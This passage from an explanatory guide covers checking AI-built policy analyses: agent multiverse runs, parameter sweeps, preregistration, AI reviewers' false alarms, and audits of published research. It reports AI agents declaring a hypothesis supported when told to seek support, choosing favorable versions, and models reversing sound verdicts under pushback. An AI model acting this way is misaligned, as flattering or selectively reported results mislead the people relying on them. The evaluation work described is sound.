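| Typical overlap in choices between two of the group's estimates | about 45% | about 45% | 70% |
| Estimates that could not rule out zero effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |

Claude Code tried three times as many versions as the human teams did, and its versions were about as varied. Codex tried as many versions as the human teams, but its versions were more alike. Most estimates in all three groups were too uncertain to rule out zero, so the agents broadly agreed with the human teams. But both agents chose from a narrower range of country samples.

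Agents can also share a habit that repeated runs will not reveal. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents study trends in ten years of stock trading data, a task modeled on a study with 164 human teams. All 150 agents fitted a straight trend line, and none tried a method based on relative changes, which 58 percent of the human teams had used. The wording of the instructions may have steered the agents toward a trend line, but a user who saw 150 similar analyses could not tell from them that most experts work differently.

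The same experiment shows why the spread among agents is a poor measure of uncertainty. One question was how fast trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6 percent a year, while those that measured it in shares found a fall of nearly 5 percent. The middle half of the Claude agents' answers covered a range of 10.7 percentage points. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, 34 of them used shares and the range shrank to 1.7 points. The data were the same and "volume" was just as ambiguous, but the Codex agents chose one meaning more consistently.

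Letting the agents discuss their work doesn't solve this. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Agents that then saw the five top-rated reports moved much closer together, but mostly by copying. On the volume question, 87 percent of the agents counting dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those counting shares switched to dollars.

The spread can also be too wide. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) collected 4,392 versions of the immigration analysis that had passed an AI review. The middle 95 percent of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single version. A reader who sees only one version's interval would therefore greatly underestimate how much the answer depends on the analyst. But the researchers had told some agents to believe that immigration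 strengthens support for welfare and others to believe the opposite, so the range partly reflects those instructions. It describes what these agents tried and does not give the probability that the true effect lies inside it.

AI analysts may also stay too close to a published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reanalyses of 82 studies. Repeated AI runs generally disagreed most on the studies where people disagreed most. But the AI estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects and only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. The agents had the published paper and were testing its claim, while the people may have felt freer to choose their own approach.

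The most reliable result a user gets from such an exercise is the list of choices on which agents disagree. If half of them count dollars and half count shares, the user learns that the question needs to specify which to count. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers, which makes such disagreements more likely to show up.

### Parameter sweeps for cost estimates

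A cost estimate often has no regression to vary, but it has parameters. In a parameter sweep, the checker recalculates the result over a range of values for each uncertain parameter. For the school lunches, the formula is:

cost = 250,000 pupils × share who eat × 180 days × state's cost per lunch

Suppose the legislature will approve the plan only if it costs no more than $125 million a year. The table gives the cost in millions of dollars.

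| Share who eat | $3.00 per lunch | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108.0 | 115.2 | 122.4 | 129.6 |
| 85% | 114.8 | 122.4 | 130.1 | 137.7 |
| 90% | 121.5 | 129.6 | 137.7 | 145.8 |
| 95% | 128.3 | 136.8 | 145.4 | 153.9 |

The original estimate used a share of 80 percent and a cost of $3.20 per lunch. The plan stays within the limit if either the share rises to 85 percent or the cost rises to $3.40, but exceeds it if both rise, so it is important to vary uncertain parameters together.

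The checker can also solve for the value at which the conclusion flips. At $3.20 per lunch, the cost would be $144 million if every eligible pupil ate, so the plan reaches the limit when the share is

125 ÷ 144 = 0.87

This turns a vague worry about the assumptions into a question someone can investigate, though not with the sweep itself, of whether more than 87 percent of eligible pupils will eat a free lunch. Modelers also need evidence for the range of values they test. If they vary every parameter by 10 percent in each direction, they treat a figure from payroll records as no more certain than a guess.

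### Testing against a past outcome or an official model

A past case can supply that evidence. Suppose a county with 25,000 eligible pupils made lunches free last year. At the original share of 80 percent, the model predicts 25,000 × 0.80 × 180 = 3.6 million lunches. If the county actually served 4.2 million, the share was 93 percent, and at that share the statewide plan would cost about $134 million.

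The test is fair only if the model uses information that was available before the event. An AI assistant may know how a well-known policy turned out, so an obscure local case or a very recent one is safer. Comparing the model with a simple rule, such as predicting the same number as last year, also helps. If the rule does better, the model's extra detail isn't improving the forecast. One county may be unusual, and a good record over a few years is weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast for 2050, as the Swiss pension case showed.

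When a government office has published its own estimate, the checker should try to account for the whole gap. Suppose the state's budget office puts the lunch plan at $150 million, or $34.8 million more than the original estimate. The checker replaces one assumption at a time with the official one:

- a share of 95 percent instead of 80 adds $21.6 million
- a cost of $3.40 per lunch instead of $3.20 adds about $8.6 million
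- the remaining $4.6 million turns out to be administration, which the assistant's model left out

The first two lines are disagreements about assumptions, and the checker can look up the evidence for each. The third is an omission that no sweep would have found, because the formula had no term for it. Changing the order of the replacements would slightly change the first two amounts but not their total.

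An official figure can also be wrong. If the assistant took its assumptions from the budget office's report, agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is correct.

### Fixing the list beforehand

The obvious objection to all this is that a user with eight versions, or 4,000, can quote the one they like best. If a program has no effect, each version has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant one at the usual threshold. With 20 unrelated versions, the chance of at least one false finding is

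1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Versions of the same analysis overlap, so the real chance is lower, but searching now takes little time or money. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents tried 100 versions and picked one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Agents with opposite beliefs about immigration got nearly the same results in their first ten versions. The gap grew as they used their results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which version to report. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

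Readers can't easily spot this from the finished report. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the chosen analyses, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of the 40 they saw.

The remedy is to write down the list of versions before calculating any results. In both their projects, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the options. A second agent then rejected the invalid ones and chose the significance test before any agent ran an alternative version. A user can do something similar by asking one AI system for the list and another for additions, then sending the agreed list to a colleague before the analysis starts. The user should also say which version will supply the headline number.

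The list should include a rule for drawing a conclusion from the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. In 12 of the 20 runs with that instruction, Claude Code had written no rule in advance, and it declared support in at least ten of those 12. For the job-training program, the rule could be that the state will call the program worthwhile only if at least six of the eight versions show a gain of $1,000 or more.

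Someone can still bias a fixed list by filling it with slight variations of a favorable option, which is a reason to report results for each option instead of only counting versions. Leaving an option out can matter just as much. When Gao and Xiao had another company's model repeat their ten assessments, the share of versions supporting one paper's claim rose from 10 to 46 percent. The second model never proposed correcting for a trend that began before the change the paper studied.

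In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) object that any fixed list will miss choices nobody anticipated. They propose drawing up the list from code that many AI analysts have already written. A user can combine the two approaches by letting agents explore one part of the data, settling the list, and then running the listed choices on the rest. If an important choice turns up later, the user can add it and mark it as a late addition.

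None of this stops an analyst from running everything in private and then writing the list to suit the result. Miao and colleagues offer a way to measure how unusual the version behind a published claim is. They take the share of versions with a result at least as high as the quoted one and the share with a result at least as low, and double the smaller of the two. If 10 of 1,000 versions show a gain at least as large as the one in a speech, the value is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Among the human teams' immigration results, 13.5 percent had a value below 0.05, compared with about 5 percent expected from random picks among the agents' versions. A low value is a good reason to ask why the analyst chose that version, but it doesn't make the result wrong, since the best analysis may be an unusual one.

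## Using AI reviewers and sorting out false alarms

Most of the checks described so far take a person hours. An AI reviewer, a language model instructed to find errors in an analysis, can attempt many of them quickly and cheaply. It returns a list of suspected errors, which is often long. Some are real, some are matters of opinion, and some are the reviewer's own mistakes. Someone has to sort them before any are raised in public debate.

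### Setting up the review

The user gives the full replication package to two reviewers, preferably models from different companies, in separate sessions so that neither sees what the other found. Each reviewer recomputes the headline number before seeing the published one, and also opens the cited sources. It then lists every problem it finds, with the line or sentence concerned, the evidence, and the effect on the headline number. A third model, the adjudicator, tries to refute each item on the combined list by repeating the calculation or going back to the source. Whatever it can't refute goes to a person.

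The instructions given to an AI reviewer make a large difference to how many errors it finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and counted how many each of twelve AI systems found. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7 on the astrophysics papers. "Tools" means the model could run code and download other papers.

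| Setup | Numerical errors found | Mathematical errors found | All planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request, no tools | 56% | 33% | 37% |
| One-sentence request, with tools | 42% | 19% | 29% |
| Detailed instructions, no tools | 79% | 55% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions, with tools | 91% | 71% | 61% |

The model read each paper and replied without running any scripts when given the one-sentence request, although it could have run them. It wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the detailed instructions. Those instructions were 978 lines long, but the length isn't essential. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a concise version, it found more of the errors in astrophysics and slightly fewer in machine learning than with the full version.

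Even detailed instructions don't guarantee that an AI model will carry out every check. The same agent could have downloaded the papers an article cited but never did. Zubeldia's team also built a reviewer that has to read the cited papers, and it caught 47 percent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. Requiring this reading gave no advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the AI models had already learned that literature. They are unlikely to have learned a county's budget report as well, so required reading would probably help in reviewing a policy model, as it did in astrophysics.

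Newer models miss far fewer errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested AI reviewers on policy evaluations and found that the first reasoning models caught about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July one caught 99 percent of the errors in papers that contained only one. The models also assessed their own reliability poorly, so a user can't rely on a reviewer's stated confidence to decide which findings need no human check.

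### Why most of the flags can be false

A reviewer that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a list that is mostly wrong, because a typical model has far more sound steps than faulty ones. Suppose a cost estimate has 200 steps, such as reading a file, merging two tables or applying a parameter, and two of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 3 percent of sound steps. On average, it produces:

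- real errors flagged: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6
- sound steps flagged: 198 × 0.03 = 5.9

Only 1.6 of the 7.5 flags, about one in five, are real. Suppose an adjudicator keeps 90 percent of the real flags and drops 80 percent of the false ones.

| | After the reviewer | After the adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors on the list | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| False alarms on the list | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Share of flags that are real | 21% | 55% |
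| Share of the two errors still on the list | 80% | 72% |

The person who makes the final check now has two or three items instead of seven or eight, and about half are real errors. But the adjudicator sometimes throws out a real error. The improvement also depends on the adjudicator making different mistakes from the reviewer, and AI models tend to make the same ones. If the adjudicator dropped only 40 percent of the false flags, 29 percent of the remaining flags would be real errors.

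A count of flags says little about whether a model is wrong. With no errors at all in its 200 steps, the cost estimate would still get six flags on average, compared with 7.5 when two steps are wrong. The adjudicator doesn't fully solve this problem. A sound step has a 0.6 percent chance of being flagged and then surviving (0.03 × 0.2), so the chance that an error-free model ends up with at least one surviving flag is

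1 − 0.994^200 = 0.70

That assumes the false alarms are independent of each other. An auditor who ran this system on a thousand flawless models could truthfully report that 70 percent had at least one flag that survived adjudication.

A flag is more likely to be right when errors are common. If 20 of the 200 steps were wrong, the reviewer alone would flag 16 of them, along with about five correct steps.

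False alarms look much rarer in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. When the systems reviewed the original papers, with no planted errors, most had fewer than 10 percent of their flags judged clearly false. But a flag can be correct and still trivial, such as one about a caption that doesn't match its figure, while the invented example counts only errors that would matter to someone checking a headline number. Other AI models judged the flags, with little human checking. The rate of false alarms also varied by type of flag. Pooled across the leading systems, 3 percent of the flags about general issues were false, but 30 percent of those about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

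Some AI reviewers flag most of the cases they check. *PROBE* (not the paper of the same name about software bugs) tested an AI judge that decides whether customer-facing agents broke a policy. Two of the researchers labeled 207 cases by hand and found 42 violations. The judge caught 38 of them but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases with no violation, so 24 percent of its flags were right.

Flagging too much is easier to correct than flagging too little, provided an adjudicator reviews the flags afterward. The adjudicator can remove false alarms, but it will seldom catch errors that nobody flagged unless it also searches for them. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI systems, searches its test logs for signs that a model cheated. Its staff found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers and then pare down the false positives.

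### A hundred papers that journals had accepted

Refine, co-founded by Ben Golub, a professor of economics and computer science at Northwestern University, sells an AI reviewer to economists. The reviewer looks for errors in mathematics and empirical strategy, unclear passages and inconsistencies, according to a talk summary from Princeton (2025). Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that several of the top five economics journals have tried it.

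In November 2026 *The Economist* published the results of an exercise with Refine, in an article that Cowen quotes at length. Refine randomly selected 100 papers that the five journals had accepted in the first nine months of the year. Several leading AI models reviewed each paper, and a person then looked through the results for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. The other issues were problems of interpretation or tables that didn't match the text.

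That is about 42 issues per paper. If each of the ten papers had one grave error, an editor reading the full list would find one for every 416 issues. Finding the grave errors therefore depends heavily on how well the models and the human reviewer graded severity. Even if every grade was right, with a sample of 100 the true share of papers with a grave error could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent.

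Golub had said earlier in the year that Refine found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. The wording of such results matters because a reader could cite "problems in a third", "a grave error in a tenth" and "42 issues per paper" in support of almost any opinion of economics. Refine also sells the service, so it benefits if editors believe that refereed papers contain many errors.

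It is tempting to set the one in ten beside the 84 percent of AI-written papers from Zurich with a severe error. The gap is so wide that human papers probably do have fewer serious errors, but nobody can read its size from these two numbers. Only the journal papers had been through referees and editors, and the two exercises also differed in other ways:

- Different systems did the reviewing, and nobody has shown that "grave" and "severe" mean the same thing.
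- A person looked over Refine's serious findings, while nobody has checked all of the Zurich flags.
- The top journals publish theory as well as data analysis, and a theory paper has no data file to merge incorrectly.

A fair comparison would mix policy evaluations produced by people with those produced by AI, remove anything that reveals their origin, and have the same reviewers and human experts grade them all.

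### Errors that nobody has pointed to

Refine was also one of the tools in a small experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), he gave AI models four published theory papers, including one of his own. Each contained an error that he had helped identify or correct.

The cleanest test was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel Prize. More than 2,000 works have cited it, and *Econometrica* published the correction by Toda and a co-author only in May 2026. In part of the proof, Tirole considers three ways interest rates could behave over time and concludes that the rate settles at a particular long-run value in each. In one of the three, the proof doesn't rule out that the rate instead keeps rising while the economy's capital shrinks toward zero.

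Toda asked four systems whether the proof was correct, and each initially accepted the result. Refine's $50 report listed several issues that he considered nitpicking. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro came closest to catching the error, saying that the result and core logic were correct but the proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda asked about the faulty step, ChatGPT agreed that it didn't follow. After several more prompts, it built a counterexample that differed from the published one and came with a complete proof. Toda had turned off web search and the model's memory, so ChatGPT probably found the counterexample itself.

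Toda concludes that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but doesn't reliably find the flaw. The evidence from the other three papers he tested is less clear-cut. ChatGPT Pro found the error in a 1992 paper on the first prompt and supplied a proof that Toda thought more elegant than his own published correction. It also found the gaps in his own paper immediately. But corrections to both papers had been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. Toda had also told the models which proposition to check, which narrowed the search considerably.

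All four papers were flawed, so the experiment can't show how the models would respond to a mistaken objection. Claude and Gemini repeatedly endorsed a proof and then reversed their verdict when Toda pressed them. If they would do the same for a mistaken critic, a determined user could get a model to find fault with a sound analysis. A user can test for this simply by raising an objection they know is false and seeing whether the model accepts it.

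Toda used AI models from May 2026, and stronger ones have followed, but his experience suggests a better way to ask for a review. A user who lacks the expertise to name the faulty step in a model can still have a reviewer attack each step in turn. Asking "Is this cost estimate right?" invites the answer that Toda first received. Asking the reviewer to "Find a reason why fewer than 80 percent or more than 80 percent of pupils would eat a free lunch" directs it to the assumption that determines the cost. Starting a new session for each assumption on the list takes little effort.

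### An audit of two economists

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are among the best-known researchers on inequality, and supporters of wealth taxes often cite their estimates. In October 2026 an AI audit of 138 of their papers appeared on a public website. The economist Tyler Cowen brought it to wide attention. Cowen (2026), in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, quotes these results:

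- 2,035 problems in total
- 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number
- at least one such problem in 69 percent of the papers
- 97 percent of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the paper's claim look too strong

The findings are the project's own, and nobody appears to have confirmed them as a whole. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reports that the website cites no independent review. Cowen thanks an anonymous reader for the work, so the public doesn't know who ran it. Neither Saez nor Zucman appears to have published a reply.

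The design follows good practice. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. According to the project's description, they obtained the replication data, recomputed the headline numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics, and checked whether cited works supported the claims. A third agent tried to refute every reported problem and discarded those it could refute. It also looked for problems both auditors had missed and graded everything that remained. It isn't clear whether anyone tried to refute the problems the third agent added.

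#### What the counts can support

The audit has no comparison group. If the same system reviewed 138 papers by economists who oppose wealth taxes, it might find serious problems in 30 percent of them or in 90 percent. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether Saez and Zucman make more mistakes than their colleagues. In the invented example, 70 percent of flawless models had a surviving flag. The similarity to 69 percent is a coincidence, because the example's rates are made up. But until someone measures how often the findings are false, a large share of papers with at least one finding is weak evidence that the papers are flawed.

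The 97 percent is more striking, because honest mistakes should make a claim look too weak about as often as too strong. The authors may have checked unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, as many researchers probably do. But the grading could also produce this pattern. The adjudicator graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. An error that made the claim look too weak doesn't undermine it, so it could easily have been graded "minor" and left out of the 97 percent. Running the audit on other economists' papers would help to separate these explanations.

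One finding graded major shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. In a July 2026 working paper, Ben Tippet and Zucman propose that British households with more than £100 million pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year, with income tax counting toward that minimum. A household with £200 million would owe at least £4 million, so if it already pays £1 million in income tax, it would pay £3 million in new tax.

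The revenue depends on how much tax these households pay now. Tippet and Zucman estimate £10.41 billion for 2026. The audit took its tax rates from research that the paper cites and arrived at £8.01 billion, 23 percent less. If Tippet and Zucman misread that research, the error is consequential. If they had a reason to use other rates, the difference is a disagreement about a parameter, and the paper should report both figures. As with the tariff formula, someone would have to read the cited research to decide which it is. The paper's cover describes it as a discussion document that hasn't been peer reviewed, so the audit's totals include at least one unreviewed draft.

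#### How the audit entered the debate

Cowen wrote on October 28 that "we need a radical revaluation" of the two economists' work and of the policy arguments based on it. EconoTimes reported the totals the next day and said that 69 percent of the papers had at least one issue. That figure seems to refer to serious problems only, because it directly follows the count of 147 serious problems in the passage Cowen quotes. The papers also averaged almost 15 problems each, so it would be odd if nearly a third of them had none.

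The 2,035 figure had thus become a headline number itself, from an AI-built analysis that few of the people repeating it could check. It should be held to the same standards as a cost estimate. The project did publish its findings paper by paper, which is more than many critics do, and anyone can look up an entry and test it. Experts with no stake in the dispute could next check a random sample. If they examined 30 of the 147 serious findings and confirmed 24, the share of all 147 that are correct would probably be between 63 and 90 percent. This check would take a few weeks and be far more informative than the total.

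Until someone does this, a politician can fairly say that an anonymous AI audit disputes the £10.41 billion figure, and explain why. Saying that AI has found 147 serious errors in the case for a wealth tax would treat unconfirmed flags as errors.

### When experts check the flags

A similar audit in astrophysics has already received some expert attention. In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that a project using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Computer scientist Greg Durrett argues in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) that many of these are the AI's own errors. His colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at several of the findings about papers he knew.

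The first item on the list was a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he didn't consider it an error. The audit's replacement claim relied heavily on one calibration method that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, because he had criticized its claim in another paper he co-wrote.

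The project was also smaller than its announcement of 50,000 audited papers suggested. The system screened most of those papers only for problems such as retractions, copied text and leftover chatbot phrases, and that screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers. Torrey chose papers he knew instead of a random sample, so his results don't give an error rate for the list. They do show that a leading model can present a difference of opinion as a major error, and the Saez and Zucman audit used the same model as one of its two auditors.

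Conventional software can raise false alarms too. The GRIM test checks whether an average is arithmetically possible. If ten people each answer one question on a scale from 1 to 5, the average must be a multiple of 0.1, so a reported 3.45 can't be right. But if each person answers two questions and the researchers average them, multiples of 0.05 are possible and 3.45 can be correct. According to trustworthy.scientific.claims' *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (2026), three researchers at a meeting in September 2026 asked developers of at least five error-checking tools how they handled averages of several questions. Most hadn't known about the problem, and only one had explicitly allowed for it.

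A good way to test an adjudicator is to have an expert judge the same findings without knowing what it decided. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in the notes that AI systems write after doctors' appointments, using a panel of AI models to reject doubtful findings. A physician on the research team judged 30 findings blind, of which the panel had upheld 21 and rejected nine. The physician agreed with 20 of the 21 upheld findings, which is reassuring, though with so few cases the true agreement rate could be as low as 77 percent.

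The physician also tended to endorse the nine findings that the panel had rated as important but rejected. The panel was therefore stricter than a practicing doctor and probably threw out some real errors. Without the rejected findings, the test would have measured only false alarms. Someone checking a policy model can copy the method with one expert, a dozen accepted flags and a dozen rejected ones.

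### Letting the authors reply

People who built a model can often settle a flag faster than any outsider, because they know why they wrote each line. The Institute for Replication, whose teams re-examined 110 published papers, has turned this into a routine. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* describes the steps:

1. Abel Brodeur or another board member reviews the team's report, including its tone.
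2. The institute sends the report to the original authors.
3. If they don't answer, they get a reminder a few months later, and the institute releases the report after six months.
4. If they do answer, the team may revise its report, especially if the authors show that a reanalysis was unreasonable.
5. The authors may then revise their reply.

Authors replied quickly, perhaps because their papers were recent. After the exchanges, some disagreement remained over 23 percent of the articles, mostly about whether a reanalysis was valid and never about whether a coding error existed.

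This pattern helps sort AI flags. A flag that both sides can settle by counting, such as a duplicated county, belongs in a list of errors. An objection to the comparison group belongs with the choices the analyst should vary and report, and an audit that counts both as errors inflates its total.

Neither Cowen nor EconoTimes mentions anyone sending the findings to Saez or Zucman before publication. The auditor's anonymity is a lesser problem. About 11 percent of the institute's checkers also stayed anonymous to the authors, but the institute knew who they were and had reviewed their reports. An anonymous auditor could ask a journal or university department to do the same.

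The routine works partly because the institute sends each author one report, which averages 19 pages. An AI system can produce flags faster than anyone can answer them. Replying to all 2,035 problems at ten minutes each would take more than 40 working days. Schwartz and colleagues have flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Auditors who want answers should therefore check which flags are real first, then send only the findings that could change a headline number, each with the lines of code or the page of the source needed to verify it.

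When an AI assistant built the model, there may be no human author who can reply. Asking the assistant to defend its work isn't a good substitute. Gemini kept defending Tirole's proof until Toda uploaded the published correction, and other models conceded after a few challenges. A better check is to make the proposed correction in a copy of the program, run both versions and record the two headline numbers. In the child benefit model, these would be $848 million and $400 million, and dividing each by the number of families in the raw file would show which was right.

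## Who signs off, and what a non-expert can check

Running both versions of the child benefit program shows which total is right, but someone still has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to use. In government, a named official usually makes that decision. Britain tightened its rules after mistakes in a rail model helped bring down one of its largest transport contracts. Nobody does some of the jobs in those rules when a person works alone with an AI assistant.

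### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport held a competition to run trains between London and Glasgow, on a line that earned about £720 million a year. The winning company would run the line through a subsidiary with little money, which might go bust if passenger revenue fell. To reduce that risk, the department could require the parent company to promise the subsidiary a loan. Officials used a model with 500 economic scenarios to work out how large a loan would limit defaults to 22 of them, or 4.4 percent.

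The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes two main technical mistakes. In one, officials read the model's results, which were in 2010 prices, as the sums a parent company would have to pay in later years. With inflation of 3 percent a year, for example, £100 million becomes £134 million after ten years. This mistake alone made the loan figures nearly 50 percent too low.

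The other mistake was that the model assumed revenue would fall 1.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in GDP, although the department had told bidders it would use 1.8 percent when adjusting their forecasts. At 1.8 percent, some loans would have had to be two or three times the size the department requested. With the loans it requested, about 30 percent of scenarios could have ended in default.

The competition would have failed even with a correct model, because a committee of senior officials departed from the published method and set the size of the loans partly by its own judgment. The committee asked First Group for £190 million and Virgin for £40 million.

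The department had originally built the model to work out how it would share revenue risk with the operator. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the model got no extra checks when officials started using it to set loans. Sam Laidlaw, the board member who led the inquiry, heard that colleagues had reviewed it internally, but he found no record of a model audit. The department's technical adviser had raised concerns about the loan method at least three times. Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, asked the prime minister for an audit the day before the department named First Group as the winner.

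Virgin went to court, and officials found the errors while preparing their defense. They cancelled the competition on October 3, 2012. By December the department had spent an estimated £8.9 million on staff and advisers. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost at £50 million "at the very least", according to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*.

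### One owner for each model, and two people to check it

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommends a single senior owner for each important model for as long as it is in use. When officials send a result to a minister, they should summarize the checks and confirm that the owner accepts the checks and their use of the result. If there was no time for proper checks, they should say so.

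The review also describes habits worth copying. One department holds regular meetings where each modeler has to bring an error and explain what went wrong. Several people told the review team that analysts must be free to say "no" when someone asks for more than a model can support.

Guidance called the Aqua Book followed in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles:

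- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for its purpose.
- The analyst designs the analysis and carries it out.
- The assurer reviews the analyst's checks, adds others and reports errors.
- The approver decides whether the checking was good enough.

In a small project one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The amount of checking depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. Analysts should check more if the method is new or complex, or if a decision rests on the analysis alone. They should also check a model again when they reuse it for a new purpose, which the rail officials didn't do.

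The Aqua Book treats AI mainly as a "black box", a model whose inner workings people can't easily see. It recommends expert review of the outputs, tests on data the model hasn't seen, and regular checks that its performance hasn't slipped. These checks suit a system that predicts which patients will miss appointments, for example. An AI assistant, by contrast, usually writes an ordinary script that a programmer can read. The book's rules for checking code cover that script, but they don't settle whether a second AI system can be the assurer.

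These rules still apply when officials who aren't analysts use an AI assistant. The UK government's *Quality assurance maturity model*, a self-assessment for departments, covers analysis by anyone in government, "whether they are an analyst or not". Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions* urges approvers to complete quality logs even for one-off analyses, because these often feed into important decisions.

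### Whether departments follow the rules

The National Audit Office surveyed 17 departments for *Financial modelling in government* (2022), which had 962 business-critical models between them. It looked closely at 12 models in four departments. A second analyst had often checked the work, but usually came from the same team. At the Department for Work and Pensions, this was true of every model the auditors examined. Officials in several departments said the people who commission models sometimes allow too little time and money for checking.

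The auditors had also found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models behind one department's accounts. Colleagues in the modeling teams had already reviewed those calculations, but nobody independent had. The department corrected both errors before it published the accounts. These cases show that a very large error can get past colleagues, though two cases are too few to show how often team reviews fail.

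Few outsiders could have helped check the models. The auditors searched for public information on 75 models and found none for 45 of them. Departments had not published any of the 75 models themselves. Only nine of the 17 departments had published a list of their models since 2013, and only four had updated theirs since January 2017.

Departments have since become somewhat more open. In its *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023), the UK government told them to publish lists of their business-critical models. The Department for Transport updated its *DfT register of business critical models* (2014) in November 2025, for the first time since April 2021, and the health and defense ministries publish lists too. Outsiders can use these lists to see which models to ask about, but not to confirm that anyone independent has checked them.

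### The jobs nobody does

When one person and an AI assistant do all the work, the person is the commissioner and the assistant is the analyst. Nobody is the assurer, because testing one's own code is part of the analyst's job. The person is also the approver, but has no independent evidence on which to base that approval. If the assistant decides what "rider" means without asking, it takes over part of the commissioner's job too. Furman thinks ten people with AI could do most of the work of his old White House council, but those ten could at least check each other's models.

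Several kinds of organization could supply an assurer.

| Possible assurer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's developer | Can build checks into every analysis | Doesn't know how the user will use the number, and may lose customers if answers take longer |
| A newsroom | Can refuse to print a figure until it has the files | Few modelers and short deadlines |
| A legislative budget office | Has economists, official data and a reputation for neutrality | Can't check every figure that legislators quote |
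| A think tank | Knows the subject and may be eager to find mistakes | May check only the numbers it dislikes |
| A paid checker | Has time, skill and a defined task | Depends on clients for future work |

A budget office would need to see the model as well as its results. The National Audit Office found that British Treasury staff discuss assumptions with departments and check that the outputs are plausible, but don't routinely see the models. For some large or sensitive areas of spending, the Treasury runs its own parallel model, much like the rebuild of the school lunch model.

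British public bodies can also hire the Government Actuary's Department, a team of financial risk experts within government. In *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), the department offers to review models across the public sector. The business ministry had the department audit a model of losses on loan guarantees. A newspaper or campaign group could ask a university economist instead, ideally one who doesn't share its view of the policy.

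Whoever publishes the number should act as approver and sign a short statement about the checks. For the school lunches, it might read:

"This estimate of $115.2 million a year is for the committee's first discussion. A second programmer rebuilt the model and got the same total. Nobody has tested whether 80 percent of pupils would still eat a school lunch if it were free. This figure should not be used after the June enrollment count."

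The last sentence follows the Aqua Book's advice to set a "sunset date" for an analysis. The sentence before it is the most useful because it shows a legislator where the estimate is weakest.

### What checking costs

Human checking costs an average of about $365 a study across ten economics journals and about $750 an article at the American Economic Association. Wallsten's AI bill for the whole broadband study was a few hundred dollars, so checking a model can now cost more than building it. At those prices, checkers mostly just rerun the analysis. A full search for coding errors, like the Institute for Replication's, takes 13 working days a paper, which would cost $6,500 at $500 a day.

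A check is worth its price if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. The smallest loss that justifies a check is therefore

cost of the check ÷ (chance of a consequential error × chance that the check catches it)

The table assumes that one model in ten has a consequential error, the same rate at which a review found grave errors in accepted economics papers. The chances of catching an error and the cost of the user's own time are guesses.

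| Check | Cost | Chance of catching the error | Worth doing if a wrong number would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of the user's own tests | $20 | 10% | $2,000 |
| A rerun by someone else | $365 to $750 | 20% | $18,250 to $37,500 |
| A full search lasting 13 days | $6,500 | 50% | $130,000 |

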